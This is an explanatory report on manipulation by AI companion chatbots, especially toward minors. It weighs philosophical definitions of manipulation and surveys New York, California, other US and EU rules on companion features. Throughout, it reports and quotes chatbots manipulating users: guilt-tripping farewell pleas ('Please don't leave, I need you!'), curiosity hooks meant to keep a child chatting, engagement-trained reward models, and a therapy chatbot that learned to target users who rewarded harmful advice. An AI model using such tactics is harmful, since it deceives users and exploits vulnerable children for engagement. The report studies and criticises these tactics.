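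The 1996 account is also hard to apply to nagging and peer pressure, which need not give anyone a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle (2020) therefore argues that manipulative pressure works only when people act against their own better judgement. On this view, trickery and pressure are both attempts to get somebody to make a mistake. This account fits the case of a girl who has decided to sleep but writes back anyway. It fits less well when giving in is sensible, as it may be for a parent who buys a phone to end weeks of nagging.

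### Influence that ignores reasons

Klenk defines manipulation as trying to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, while disregarding whether that method shows her any reasons she has for doing so. Whether an influence is manipulative therefore depends mainly on why somebody chose the method. Klenk applies this to notifications from Headspace, a meditation app. A reminder isn't manipulative if the developers chose it because it shows people why they might want to meditate, but it is if they would have sent it anyway to increase use.

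Chai's reward model, which scored replies by the chance that the user would write back, is a very clear case of disregard. By this test, all four practices are manipulative if the company chose them for engagement. A notification with the girl's name might not be manipulative if the developers sent it to remind her that she wanted to revise for tomorrow's test.

An obvious objection to Klenk's definition is that it covers far too much. Most sellers make no effort to reveal reasons to their customers, and parents often steer small children without explaining why, because the children couldn't follow the explanation. Klenk accepts that both are manipulation but denies that manipulation is always wrong. This is consistent, but it weakens the accusation, because a company could admit to manipulating children in Klenk's sense and ask what is wrong with that. Part of the answer is that a parent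 who sings a child to sleep is usually acting for the child's sake, while a company may not be.

### Four questions about an AI system

A chatbot may also learn to manipulate people without its designers planning it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyses such cases by incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would improve its training score. It has intent if it acts as though it were planning for that result rather than reaching it by chance. Its influence is covert to the extent that people are unaware of how it is trying to change them. Under one definition, it causes harm if the person would have been better off overall had it not acted.

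Training a model for engagement would most clearly favor the curiosity hook, which kept adults talking longest in the farewell experiments. An outsider would need many conversations with a particular app's model, or access to the model itself, to find out whether it uses the hook systematically. Daily rewards are usually ordinary software that follows rules people wrote, so questions about intent apply to the company rather than the model.

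All four criteria have awkward cases. A program that chooses maths exercises is supposed to change what pupils believe, so an incentive to influence people can't be enough to count as manipulation. Judgements of harm depend on values, and Carroll and colleagues warn that one existing definition could classify a story that plays on emotions as harmful.

They also think that manipulation probably has to be covert, which again raises the problem of guilt trips. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, treat covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation, and give guilt trips as the standard example of when it misleads.

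Definitions of dark patterns can avoid most of this dispute. *What Makes a Dark Pattern... Dark?* (Mathur et al., 2021) discusses a welfare test, which judges a design by whether it leaves users worse off, for instance in money, privacy or effort. Like the definition Rauh and colleagues use, this test requires no proof of intent. It also doesn't depend on what the user noticed.

But manipulation is different from a loss of welfare. HiWaifu's unskippable advertisements waste users' time without manipulating them. Manipulation can even leave people better off. Susser and colleagues imagine friends who know that you worry about your weight and secretly arrange for you to see articles about the calories in alcohol. You drink less, as you had wanted to, but you would probably feel manipulated if you found out.

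### Where the verdicts differ

| Practice | Hidden influence | Attempt to cause a mistake | Disregard for reasons | Carroll's four criteria | Welfare test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification with the child's name | Only if secretly timed for weak moments | Only if meant to make a trivial message seem important | Yes, if chosen for engagement | Weak case, because it is open and usually does little harm | Depends on what it interrupts |
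| "I exist solely for you" | Yes, if she believes it | Yes, if the company knows it is false | Yes, if chosen for engagement | Strong case if the model learned it from engagement and she believes it | Yes, if she loses sleep or feels guilty |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | Yes, if there is nothing to tell | Yes, if the company knows it isn't worth staying for | Yes, if chosen for engagement | Strong case if the model learned it and there is nothing to tell | Yes, if she loses sleep over it |
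| Daily reward | No, if the terms are clear | Only if the designers think she has better things to do | Yes, if chosen for engagement | Weak case, because it is open | Depends on how much use it adds |

None of the four practices is manipulative on every account of manipulation in all circumstances. The plea and the hook are manipulative on every account if the company knowingly uses them to increase engagement, the user takes them at face value, and she loses something by staying. A plea will meet these conditions more often, because a hook can be honest. If Mira says "before you go, I want to say one more thing" and then reminds the girl to pack her calculator, hardly anyone would object.

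Whether a daily reward or a notification with a name is manipulative depends much more on which account of manipulation is used. If the terms are clear and there is no secret targeting, only Klenk's account counts both as manipulation simply because the company chose them to raise engagement. Someone who thinks daily rewards are bad for children may do better to argue that they take up too much time than to insist that they are manipulative.

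### What changes when the user is a child

Several of these verdicts depend on what the user understands, and the best research on this concerns advertising. Carter and colleagues (2011), in *Children's understanding of the selling versus persuasive intent of junk food advertising*, showed a McDonald's television advertisement to 594 Australian children aged 4 to 12. By the age of 7 or 8, most understood that the advertisement was meant to sell something, and 90% of the 11- and 12-year-olds did. The idea that it was meant to persuade them is more advanced, and even in the oldest group only 40% understood it.

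Television advertisements are relatively easy for children to recognise because they show a product and interrupt the programme. An AI companion pleads only for a little more conversation, and the child may regard it as a friend. Children therefore probably don't recognise the commercial interest behind such a plea any earlier than they recognise the purpose of a hamburger advertisement, although the Australian study didn't test this.

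Many children also believe that machines can have feelings. In *"Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now"*, Kahn and colleagues (2012) had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spend about 15 minutes with a humanoid robot. An experimenter then interrupted a game and put the robot in a closet while it objected. Most of the children believed the robot was intelligent and had feelings. The 15-year-olds were less inclined than the younger children to treat it as having a mind, but more than half still did.

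A robot that a child can see and touch is probably more convincing than text on a phone, so these results may overstate how many children would believe Mira. The results are still a good reason not to assume that a 12-year-old reads "I need you!" as a harmless figure of speech.

Age therefore matters most to the hidden-influence account, because an adult may see through a plea that a child does not. Noggle's and Klenk's definitions mainly concern the influencer, so the child's misunderstanding doesn't by itself change whether the plea counts as manipulation. But it can make the offence more serious, because a company that knows a user is 12 and still lets a character beg her to stay is using a weakness it should expect.

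### Does recognising the tactic help?

Klenk thinks that defining manipulation as necessarily hidden gets the responsibility wrong, because an app would then stop being manipulative once its victim noticed what it was doing. The definition also encourages governments to educate the public, which is often politically easier than restricting companies. For AI companions, that could mean teaching 13-year-olds to resist an app's pleas while the app keeps sending them.

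Klenk also doubts that awareness is enough. In one invented example, an expert in online advertising turns 30 and starts seeing advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why they appear and tries to ignore them, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

The farewell experiments offer some evidence, but only from adults. Participants knew that Jessie was an AI, yet the plea still kept them in the conversation longer than a plain goodbye did. Of the roughly 50 people who wrote back after the plea, 54% were polite and only 2% showed curiosity. When Jessie kept pleading, one participant pointed out, with a "lol", that Jessie was about to stop existing. Another assured Jessie that it had been "more than enough".

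Advertising research also suggests that understanding advertising gives children only weak protection against it. *Does Advertising Literacy Mediate the Effects of Advertising on Children?* (Livingstone and Helsper, 2006) reviewed studies of food promotion. Teenagers understand advertising much better than young children do, but the studies did not consistently show that advertising affects teenagers less.

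Lessons about companions could still help children resist some tactics. A girl who understands that Mira won't be lonely overnight has less reason to feel guilty about leaving. The same lesson does little against a curiosity hook, because she can know that Mira is a program and still want to hear the end of a sentence Mira left unfinished.

### Friends, stories and role-play

Defenders of companion apps can point out that friends protest at goodbyes too, and a definition of manipulation that condemned every "Leaving already?" would be useless. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, goes further and argues that manipulation isn't typically bad. Cohen defines the term broadly enough to include much of the tact that makes social life easier.

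A friend who says "I wish you could stay" is normally reporting a real wish, and his protest has natural limits because he gets tired and has to go home himself. On Noggle's account, a friend who sincerely appeals to someone's sympathy isn't manipulating them, but one who sulks to get more than he thinks he deserves is. Noggle also suggests that real friendship requires people to renounce manipulating each other. A company that offers a child a friend has therefore taken on a stricter standard than a shop has.

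The comparison with stories is stronger. Novelists end chapters on cliffhangers, and people who stay up to finish a thriller don't usually complain that the author manipulated them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives playing on the emotions in drama as an example of manipulation that may not be wrong at all. If Mira and the girl are writing an adventure and the hero is hanging from a cliff when the girl says goodnight, Mira can hardly avoid ending the night on suspense.

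A companion app that uses a hook to stop a child from leaving differs from a novelist who ends a chapter on a cliffhanger. The novelist has already written the next chapter, and the reader chose the book partly for its suspense. A girl who says goodnight to the app after talking about her maths test didn't ask for a mystery. The chapter also ends at the same place for every reader, while the app can produce a hook whenever someone tries to leave.

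A user who creates a jealous character has asked for jealousy, and Carroll and colleagues accept that people can meaningfully consent to being influenced. This is a good reason not to treat every possessive line as manipulation, especially when the user is an adult who designed the character.

A child who consents to a story doesn't automatically consent to its characters influencing how she spends her real evening. When the girl writes that she has school tomorrow, she is speaking as herself, and a character can respect that without ruining the game. HiWaifu's character came close to this in the Trinity audit when it walked away within the story. A child's consent also counts for less than an adult's if she doesn't know that the company profits from her staying.

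### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if somebody intends it to be hidden, and Noggle only if somebody intends to lead the other person astray. A language model may have no intentions in the ordinary sense, and its developers may never have thought about how it handles goodbyes. Under these definitions, nobody may have manipulated the girl, even though she stayed up as late as she would have if somebody had intended it.

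Carroll and colleagues reply by defining intent without making any claim about minds. One proposal they discuss is to test whether a system would change its behaviour if that behaviour had different effects. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained comes close to meeting this standard, because it singled out the few simulated users who rewarded harmful advice, a pattern very unlikely to be accidental.

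Klenk raises the opposite possibility, that machines manipulate people almost whenever they influence them, because machines can't aim to show people reasons. In 2021, Klenk could support this by noting that most AI systems did not understand causes. Current language models can explain well why a 13-year-old should go to bed, so it is more useful to ask whether companies train them to do that or to keep her talking.

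Another reply is to look for the intention in people. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes attributing intention to an AI system based on what its designers wanted, what the product is for, or what effects were foreseeable. The last basis resembles negligence, which doesn't require intent to harm. Carroll and colleagues also cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that a manipulator need only be determined to reach a goal and reckless about how. A company fits this description if it rewards long conversations without checking why they are long.

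The law doesn't always require intent either. Proving market manipulation requires showing intent in the United States but not in the United Kingdom, and the EU's ban on manipulative AI covers a system's effects as well as its objectives.

A company's responsibility can also grow as it learns more. Developers who train a companion for engagement may not at first expect it to beg children to stay. An audit may later find that it does, or the company's own A/B test may show that the version with more hooks keeps users longer. If the company then releases that version to minors, it can no longer claim that the effect was unintended.

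## American laws on companion features for minors

New York's latest chatbot law, S9051B, lists twelve things that a chatbot may not do with a user under 18. The prohibitions mostly don't depend on intent, so a company can break the law without meaning to manipulate anyone. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). The state senate's website lists it as chapter 368 (Bot Mutiny, *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors*, 2026).

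Legislators amended the bill twice before passing it. An earlier version let private individuals sue and claim punitive damages. The Business Council of New York State, the state's main business lobby, attacked this provision in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. The final text leaves enforcement to the attorney general, whose office helped write the bill, according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026).

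The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) covers any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". This includes ChatGPT and Character.AI, and probably talking toys such as Grem. The law exempts systems for internal business use. It also exempts chatbots that only handle customer service or only help with research, efficiency or technical problems, provided they can't respond on any other topic.

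### The twelve restricted features

The examples in this table are invented, and some would fall under more than one clause.

| What the chatbot may not do with a minor | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is a human or living character, or that it feels human emotions | "I was so sad while you were at school." |
| State or imply a personal or professional relationship, or a role of authority | "I'm your best friend." |
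| Offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals | "I like the blue dress better." |
| Flatter the user or be sycophantic | "Nobody your age writes this well." |
| Bring up the user's emotions beyond a direct response to her message | "You seem lonely tonight. Are you?" |
| Use personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago | "How did the maths test go?" |
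| Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings | "I'm not a program." |
| Use any other feature that the attorney general identifies by regulation as simulating companionship or deceiving minors | Depends on the regulation |
| Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Praise for skipping meals |
| Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help | "Don't tell your mum about us." |
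| Optimise engagement in a way that overrides its safety guardrails | Carrying on a chat that a safety rule should have ended |
| Produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit material | Sexual role-play |

The first clause applies to fictional characters as well as to chatbots that claim to be real people. Mira could hardly say a line in character without suggesting she has emotions. A pirate captain in an adventure story would have the same problem, even if the child knows he isn't real. Read literally, the law therefore prohibits much of the role-play that companion apps offer, as well as pleas for the child to stay.

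The ban on personal opinions applies even when the child asks for one. If a boy asks Mira which of two songs she prefers, she can compare them but can't pick a favourite.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined. Her organisation gives the example of a chatbot that tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." Brinsa (2026) relays this example in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* and notes that the line could be encouragement or prohibited flattery. Most of the children in Kim and colleagues' study preferred the relational transcript, in which the chatbot also said that it was proud of the student, and New York will probably not allow that style.

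### The limit on remembering

The twelve-hour limit matters only when a session lasts longer than that, because the same clause also bars the use of personal information from "any previous user session". If the girl closes the app and comes back ten minutes later, Mira can no longer use what she confided. But an app might treat a chat that continues for weeks as a single session. The law doesn't define a session, so without the time limit a company could have avoided the rule by never ending one.

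The clause restricts only how the chatbot uses the conversations, so companies may still store them. It makes no exception for safety. In another example Brinsa cites from the Future of Privacy Forum, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier message to warn her.

The limit's effect on attachment is uncertain. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial with adults, memory made little difference to most of the effects of a warm chatbot. The better argument for the limit is that it makes targeting harder, because a system can't use last week's messages to learn on which evenings a particular girl is easiest to keep online.

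### Restricted until the company has checked

A company may provide the restricted features only if it has used an approved method to determine that the user isn't a minor and has no actual knowledge that the user is one. Everyone else, including adults whose age nobody has checked, gets the restricted version. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which an app treats people as adults because they typed in an adult's birth date.

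Companies can now accept a birth date that a user types in only if it shows the user is a minor. Until the state's detailed rules take effect, companies must offer at least two reasonable methods of checking age that are hard to get around. One of these must either work without a government ID or let the user stay anonymous to the company. Companies must delete the information right after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it.

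These rules address a weakness that SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC found in Europe, where a rejected child could sign up again by giving an older age. If an approved check mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult, the teenager could still get the full version, and the company would presumably have complied with the rules.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages, repayment of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If a court counted each prohibited reply separately, 40 replies could cost a company $1 million.

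It is also unclear whether one unexpected reply is enough to break the law. The definition covers "design features" that generate such replies "at any point" in an interaction. A company could argue that a single odd sentence from a language model isn't a design feature. That defence would be much weaker if investigators got similar replies a third of the time they said goodbye. Audits like the one by De Freitas and colleagues may therefore be useful evidence in court.

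### Two answers to a goodbye

The law's supporters were concerned about how chatbots reply when users say goodbye. According to Brinsa, the sponsor's memo mentions chatbots that simulate sadness when young users stop using them and make those users feel guilty so that they keep chatting.

A company would struggle to defend a chatbot that told a 13-year-old, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The message falls under at least three clauses because it makes an emotional appeal, implies a personal relationship, and suggests that the chatbot has feelings that the user's departure would hurt.

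"Before you go, I want to say one more thing" is much harder to classify under the law. It contains no flattery and claims no relationship. "I want" suggests a desire, but ordinary assistants use the phrase routinely, and a court may not regard it as a human emotion. The line appeals to curiosity, and it is unclear whether the law would count that as an emotional appeal.

The engagement clause looks more promising but covers only replies that "optimize user engagement that supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails". A reply that keeps a child talking for another minute is covered only if it overrides an existing guardrail, such as a rule that the chatbot must let users leave. The clause therefore restricts a company with few guardrails less than one with many.

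Whether the exchange is legal may depend on what the companion, Mira, says after the hook "one more thing." If she says she gets lonely at night, that statement breaks the law. If she gives a reminder to pack a calculator, neither the hook nor the reminder does. If she has nothing to add, the attorney general could treat the empty promise as a deceptive feature and prohibit it by regulation.

Without such a regulation, companies have a reason to drop the pleas but keep the hooks, which kept adults in the conversation longest in the farewell experiments. A regulation could instead require a chatbot to answer a minor's goodbye with a goodbye, unless it has urgent safety information to pass on. Companies and investigators could test compliance with that rule far more easily than they could decide whether a sentence is an emotional appeal.

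The list also does little about features outside the conversation, because most of its clauses cover what the chatbot says. None specifically covers daily rewards, leaderboards or random card draws.

### California's first law and what it lost

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Companies must tell users that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the chatbot is AI, remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours, and take measures against sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

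An early version of SB 243 dealt with engagement much more directly. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a companion from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions, and from encouraging more engagement, usage or replies. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

The removed clause would have covered Linky's random card draws and probably the curiosity hook. It was so broad that it might also have covered an ordinary follow-up question in a homework app, since any such question encourages a reply. The laboratory experiments on rewards did not compare unpredictable rewards with regular ones, so they offer little support for singling out unpredictable rewards.

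The legislature passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in the same session. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain behaviours, including encouraging self-harm, putting validation ahead of accuracy or the child's safety, and optimising engagement in a way that overrode the other safeguards. New York's engagement clause uses nearly the same wording. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, arguing that such broad restrictions could end up banning minors from these tools altogether.

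Newsom's objection has some merit, because someone who tries hard enough can make almost any language model produce a harmful reply. Every chatbot could therefore have failed the "foreseeably capable" standard. S9051B avoids that wording, but its ban on any reply that suggests human emotion is almost as demanding.

### Adam's Law

Newsom signed a different compromise, SB 1119, on September 10, 2026. Also called Adam's Law, it restricts both how long children use a chatbot and what the chatbot says to them. Most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) contains the full text.

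| | New York's S9051B | California's SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed behaviours | Flat ban | Companies must take "reasonable measures" to prevent them |
| Memory | No use of personal information from earlier sessions | Off by default |
| Time limits | None | One hour per session and two hours a day by default |
| Push notifications | No specific rule | Off by default |
| Risk assessments and independent audits | Not required | Required |
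| Who can sue | Attorney general | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm or their parents |

Only a parent can change the default settings California requires, and the settings stay in place if no parent's account is linked to the child's. The rule on memory is looser for users aged 16 and 17, for whom companies can turn memory on if they add effective safeguards. The rule also exempts information needed to keep a child safe, so a chatbot could remember a child's peanut allergy.

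The time limits work regardless of what the chatbot says. A curiosity hook might still keep a girl talking at the 40th minute, but the software has to end the session once she reaches an hour. Character.AI's active users have averaged roughly two hours a day, so a daily limit at that level would mostly affect the heaviest users. The limit applies to each company separately, however, so a determined teenager could switch to another app after reaching it on the first.

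Turning off push notifications would stop messages like Linky's. The default doesn't mention e-mail, which Character.AI has also used to prompt users to return. Such e-mails might still break the rule against suggesting that a child needs to return frequently, at least if they come from the character.

That rule also covers discouraging a child from taking breaks, so it fits the curiosity hook better than anything in New York's list. If a child says goodnight and the chatbot answers with a mystery, a court could plausibly find that it discouraged her from stopping. Saying "I need you!" conflicts with a separate rule against claiming to be capable of emotion. Other clauses cover simulated romance, excessive praise, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

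California's "reasonable measures" standard gives companies more room than New York's flat ban. A company that tests its chatbot and fixes the problems it finds has probably complied in California even if the chatbot still gives an occasional bad reply, but it may have broken the law in New York. The audits could show whether the measures work. The individual audit reports will not be public, but the attorney general must publish an annual report on the audits from 2028.

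SB 1119 may also leave California with no required break reminder for minors in the first half of 2027. It deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors, including the reminders. Unless another provision delays the deletion, it would take effect on January 1, as California laws normally do, six months before SB 1119's own child-safety duties begin.

California's business lobby was less hostile to this approach than New York's was to S9051B. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a coalition opposed the spring version of the bill unless legislators amended it, but called it an important step in the right direction.

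### Other states and Congress

New York already had a companion law when it passed S9051B. Since November 5, 2025, the earlier law has required companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and regularly remind them that they aren't talking to a human, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. These duties apply to users of all ages. The earlier law also treats unprompted questions about emotions as one of the traits that define an AI companion, as Brinsa notes. New York now forbids companions to ask minors such questions.

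*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 chatbot laws in 15 states in late August, before Governors Hochul and Newsom signed the two newest laws. At least 14 of the 16 require a disclosure or reminder. The states differ mainly in how often minors must see one.

| Longest interval between reminders for minors | States |
|---|---|
| One hour | Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Washington |
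| Three hours | California, Colorado, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island |
| No set interval | Maine, Utah |

Gluck and Fryc also track laws that restrict what a chatbot says or how it holds attention. Some prohibit features that foster emotional attachment or simulate loneliness and distress, which would cover many pleas to stay. Others prohibit chatbots from directly encouraging users to stay, discouraging breaks or rewarding long sessions. A ban on encouraging users to stay applies to the curiosity hook whether or not curiosity counts as an emotion. Other laws require age checks or tools for parents, or limit advertising and therapy-like advice.

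Some states may regulate toys with chatbots separately. By late August, New York's legislature had passed a bill on these toys, S 9408, and one chamber of California's legislature had passed another.

Congress has moved more slowly. The House passed the KIDS Act, which would require a chatbot to tell every user every three hours that it isn't human. Senate committees approved the Youth AI Privacy Act and the CHATBOT Act.

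The best-known federal proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in October 2025. It would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to verify every user's age. The bill is not on Gluck and Fryc's August list of bills that had passed at least one chamber and a few that had cleared a committee, so it had probably not passed either chamber by then. It does not appear to have become law since.

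A full ban would remove the need to sort good replies from bad ones. But it would also take companions away from the many teenagers who use them lightly, and it could push others toward general assistants, depending on how courts interpret the ban's definition of a companion.

### Do reminders and disclosures work?

There is little direct evidence that reminders make minors end conversations with an AI companion sooner, and no published trial appears to have tested this.

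Many users would never see a reminder that comes after three hours of continuous chat. The average active user of Character.AI chats for less than three hours a day, so she would not get one even if she did it all in one sitting. An hourly reminder would reach more people, but not a child who opens the app 20 times a day for five minutes each time.

Teenagers who do see a reminder can easily dismiss it. TikTok tested a prompt that appeared after an hour of use and asked teenagers to stop or enter a passcode to continue. According to internal documents that became public in 2024, average use fell only from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. People may react differently to an interruption in a conversation than to one in a stream of videos, but the result is a good reason to expect little from reminders alone.

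Most users already know that a chatbot isn't human, as the adults in the farewell experiments did, which limits the value of disclosing it. Disclosure is probably most useful for young children and for teenagers who talk to a chatbot presented as a therapist.

Some researchers also worry that reminders could hurt isolated users. A boy who has nobody else to confide in may take "you are talking to an AI" to mean that nobody cares, just when he is most upset. He might also have opened up to the chatbot precisely because it wasn't a person and couldn't judge him, in which case he learns nothing useful from the notice. This argument is plausible but rests mostly on how people describe their relationships with chatbots, and nobody has measured how often a reminder makes a lonely teenager feel worse.

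The wording and timing of the reminder probably matter. "It's half past eleven and you said you had school tomorrow" gives a child a reason to stop chatting, while "I have no feelings" may only embarrass them. But New York's memory clause could prevent the chatbot from mentioning school if the child had brought it up in an earlier session.

California's SB 1119 requires companies to test every two years whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. These tests won't show whether the features shorten sessions or improve sleep. Companies could test this by showing reminders at different intervals to randomly chosen groups of minors, and regulators could ask for the results.

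### Free speech

Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says New York's vague wording raises First Amendment concerns. The ban on personal opinions looks especially vulnerable because it restricts what a chatbot says even when the reply harms no one. The ban on sexually explicit material is much easier to defend.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law that barred shops from selling violent video games to minors. The court held that games are speech, even though players interact with them, and that minors have free-speech rights. But in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check their users' ages, because states may keep pornography from children.

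New York can reply that it regulates the design of a product, and that a machine has no opinions to express. But the early ruling in Garcia's case let Character.AI rely on its users' right to receive the characters' output, and a teenager who wants to write a story with a fictional human character has a serious claim under *Brown*. New York could more easily defend a ban on chatbots begging minors to stay, which protects a user's stated choice to leave, than a ban on all fictional characters with feelings.

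No court appears to have ruled on S9051B as of early December 2026. If a judge strikes down some of its clauses, a severability provision is meant to keep the rest in force.

### Age checks and lost tools

The Business Council argues that S9051B raises privacy and security problems. Adults who want an assistant with a personality will have to verify their age first, and a company that handles millions of ID cards or face scans is an attractive target for hackers. The law's requirements to delete the data and offer an alternative to government ID reduce this risk only if companies follow them.

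California gives companies two ways to avoid most of this. They can rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store instead of collecting documents themselves, or they can skip the age check and apply the main child protections to everyone. The age signal is only as reliable as the information behind it, and a child who uses a parent's phone may be identified as an adult.

Companies could also stop serving minors rather than comply. The Business Council told legislators in a memo that an earlier version of the New York bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*). Tech:NYC warns that companies may restrict tutoring tools, homework help and coding assistants. Another trade group, CCIA, wanted the rules to apply only to children under 13 (Sepe, 2026,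 *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*).

An ordinary homework assistant can drop most of the twelve features with little loss. Children in Kim and colleagues' study still rated a chatbot that disclaimed feelings as fairly helpful. The exemption for research tools may not help, though, because most assistants can talk about anything, and a tutor that remembers which topics a pupil struggled with last week may be using a matter "personal to the user".

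Some useful activities, such as practising social skills, would be harder to protect. A shy boy who wants to rehearse asking a classmate to a party needs the chatbot to play a human, which the first clause of New York's law seems to forbid. An exception for role-play that the user requests and can end at any time would allow this, but companies would try to fit most of their companion characters into it.

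Limiting the rules to children under 13 would avoid these problems for teenagers, but it would also remove their protection. The boys in the two best-known lawsuits were 14 and 16.

### Fifty sets of rules

Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to a later edition of the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Companies complain that they will have to follow rules that differ by state. This is a real burden for a small developer, which may need one system for New York's session-based memory rule, another for California's parental settings, and different reminder intervals elsewhere.

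Large companies can comply by applying the strictest rule everywhere, as they sometimes do with privacy laws. New York's law would then in effect determine how a chatbot talks to children in Texas, although the law applies only to users in New York.

A federal law could replace the differing state laws, and members of both parties support regulation. Democrats introduced 53% of the chatbot bills counted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), and Republicans introduced 46%. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, but Congress has not passed rules to replace the states' own.

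The differences between states could also produce the missing evidence. From July 2027, California will cap children's time by default while New York restricts what the chatbot says to them. Researchers who start measuring teenagers' sleep and chatbot use in both states before January could compare the changes with those in a state with neither approach.

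## Rules outside the United States

New York and California list chatbot behaviours that companies must prevent. Rules elsewhere depend more on how a chatbot affects its users, how the company handles their data, or what risks the service creates. Few were written specifically for AI companions. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service in May, found that the EU had no framework specific to AI companions and that very few countries had proposed one. The European Commission has since proposed two laws that would affect AI companions.

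### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain uses of AI since February 2, 2025. Article 5(1)(a) bans systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

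If Mira answered a 13-year-old's goodnight with "Please don't leave, I need you!", an authority would have to prove each element of at least one of the two bans to fine the company.

| Element | Which ban | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A manipulative or deceptive technique | (a) | Auditors have recorded such pleas in several apps |
| Exploitation of a vulnerability due to age | (b) | Accounts registered to 13- to 15-year-olds have received similar messages |
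| Material distortion of the user's behaviour | Both | Adults stayed longer after a plea, but nobody has tested minors |
| Appreciable impairment of her ability to make an informed decision | (a) | Depends on whether she believes that Mira needs her |
| Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Both | No study has measured what pleas do to minors |

The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 tie the word "purposefully" to the product's intended use, not the developer's intention, as SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC explain. The word could therefore cover the plea even if a reward model produced it without anyone asking for it. The guidelines also recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training. Both bans cover a system's effects as well as its objectives, so a company can't avoid either ban by showing that it never meant to keep children up. The guidelines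 don't bind the courts, however, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the article differently.

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities is the easier one to apply to a child, because the authority doesn't have to prove that Mira deceived the child or impaired her ability to make an informed decision. The guidelines include an example similar to a companion app, a game that studies each child's behaviour and gives unpredictable, personalised rewards to encourage compulsive play. A company could still object that Mira pleads with adults in the same words, and so doesn't exploit anyone's age. That defence would be weak if the company knew that many of its users were 13.

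Significant harm is the hardest element to prove. The Commission's 2021 proposal mentioned physical and psychological harm, but the final text refers only to "significant harm". SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC conclude from the guidelines that psychological harm still counts. In the Commission's examples, a companion meets the threshold by causing dependence that can lead to self-harm or harm to others. The Clinique and BEUC criticise this threshold because, in their view, it tolerates a certain level of manipulation.

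A single plea falls far short of that level. In the farewell experiments with adults, a plea kept people in the conversation 26 seconds longer than a plain goodbye did. At that rate, even ten pleas a night would add less than five minutes. An authority would have to show that the pleas contributed to something larger, such as months of lost sleep or withdrawal from friends. The guidelines allow it to consider cumulative effects and the victim's vulnerability, and the harm only has to be reasonably likely. But the authority would still need to separate the effect of the pleas from the other reasons a lonely girl uses the app.

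The best evidence is probably in the company's own A/B tests and chat logs. If they showed that pleas kept minors talking past midnight, an authority would have a strong case on distortion and the start of a case on harm. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have fined a companion company under Article 5.

SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC also point out that loneliness and grief don't count as vulnerabilities under Article 5(1)(b), although companions appeal particularly to lonely and grieving people. This gap matters more for adults, because the article protects a 13-year-old on the basis of her age, whether or not she is lonely.

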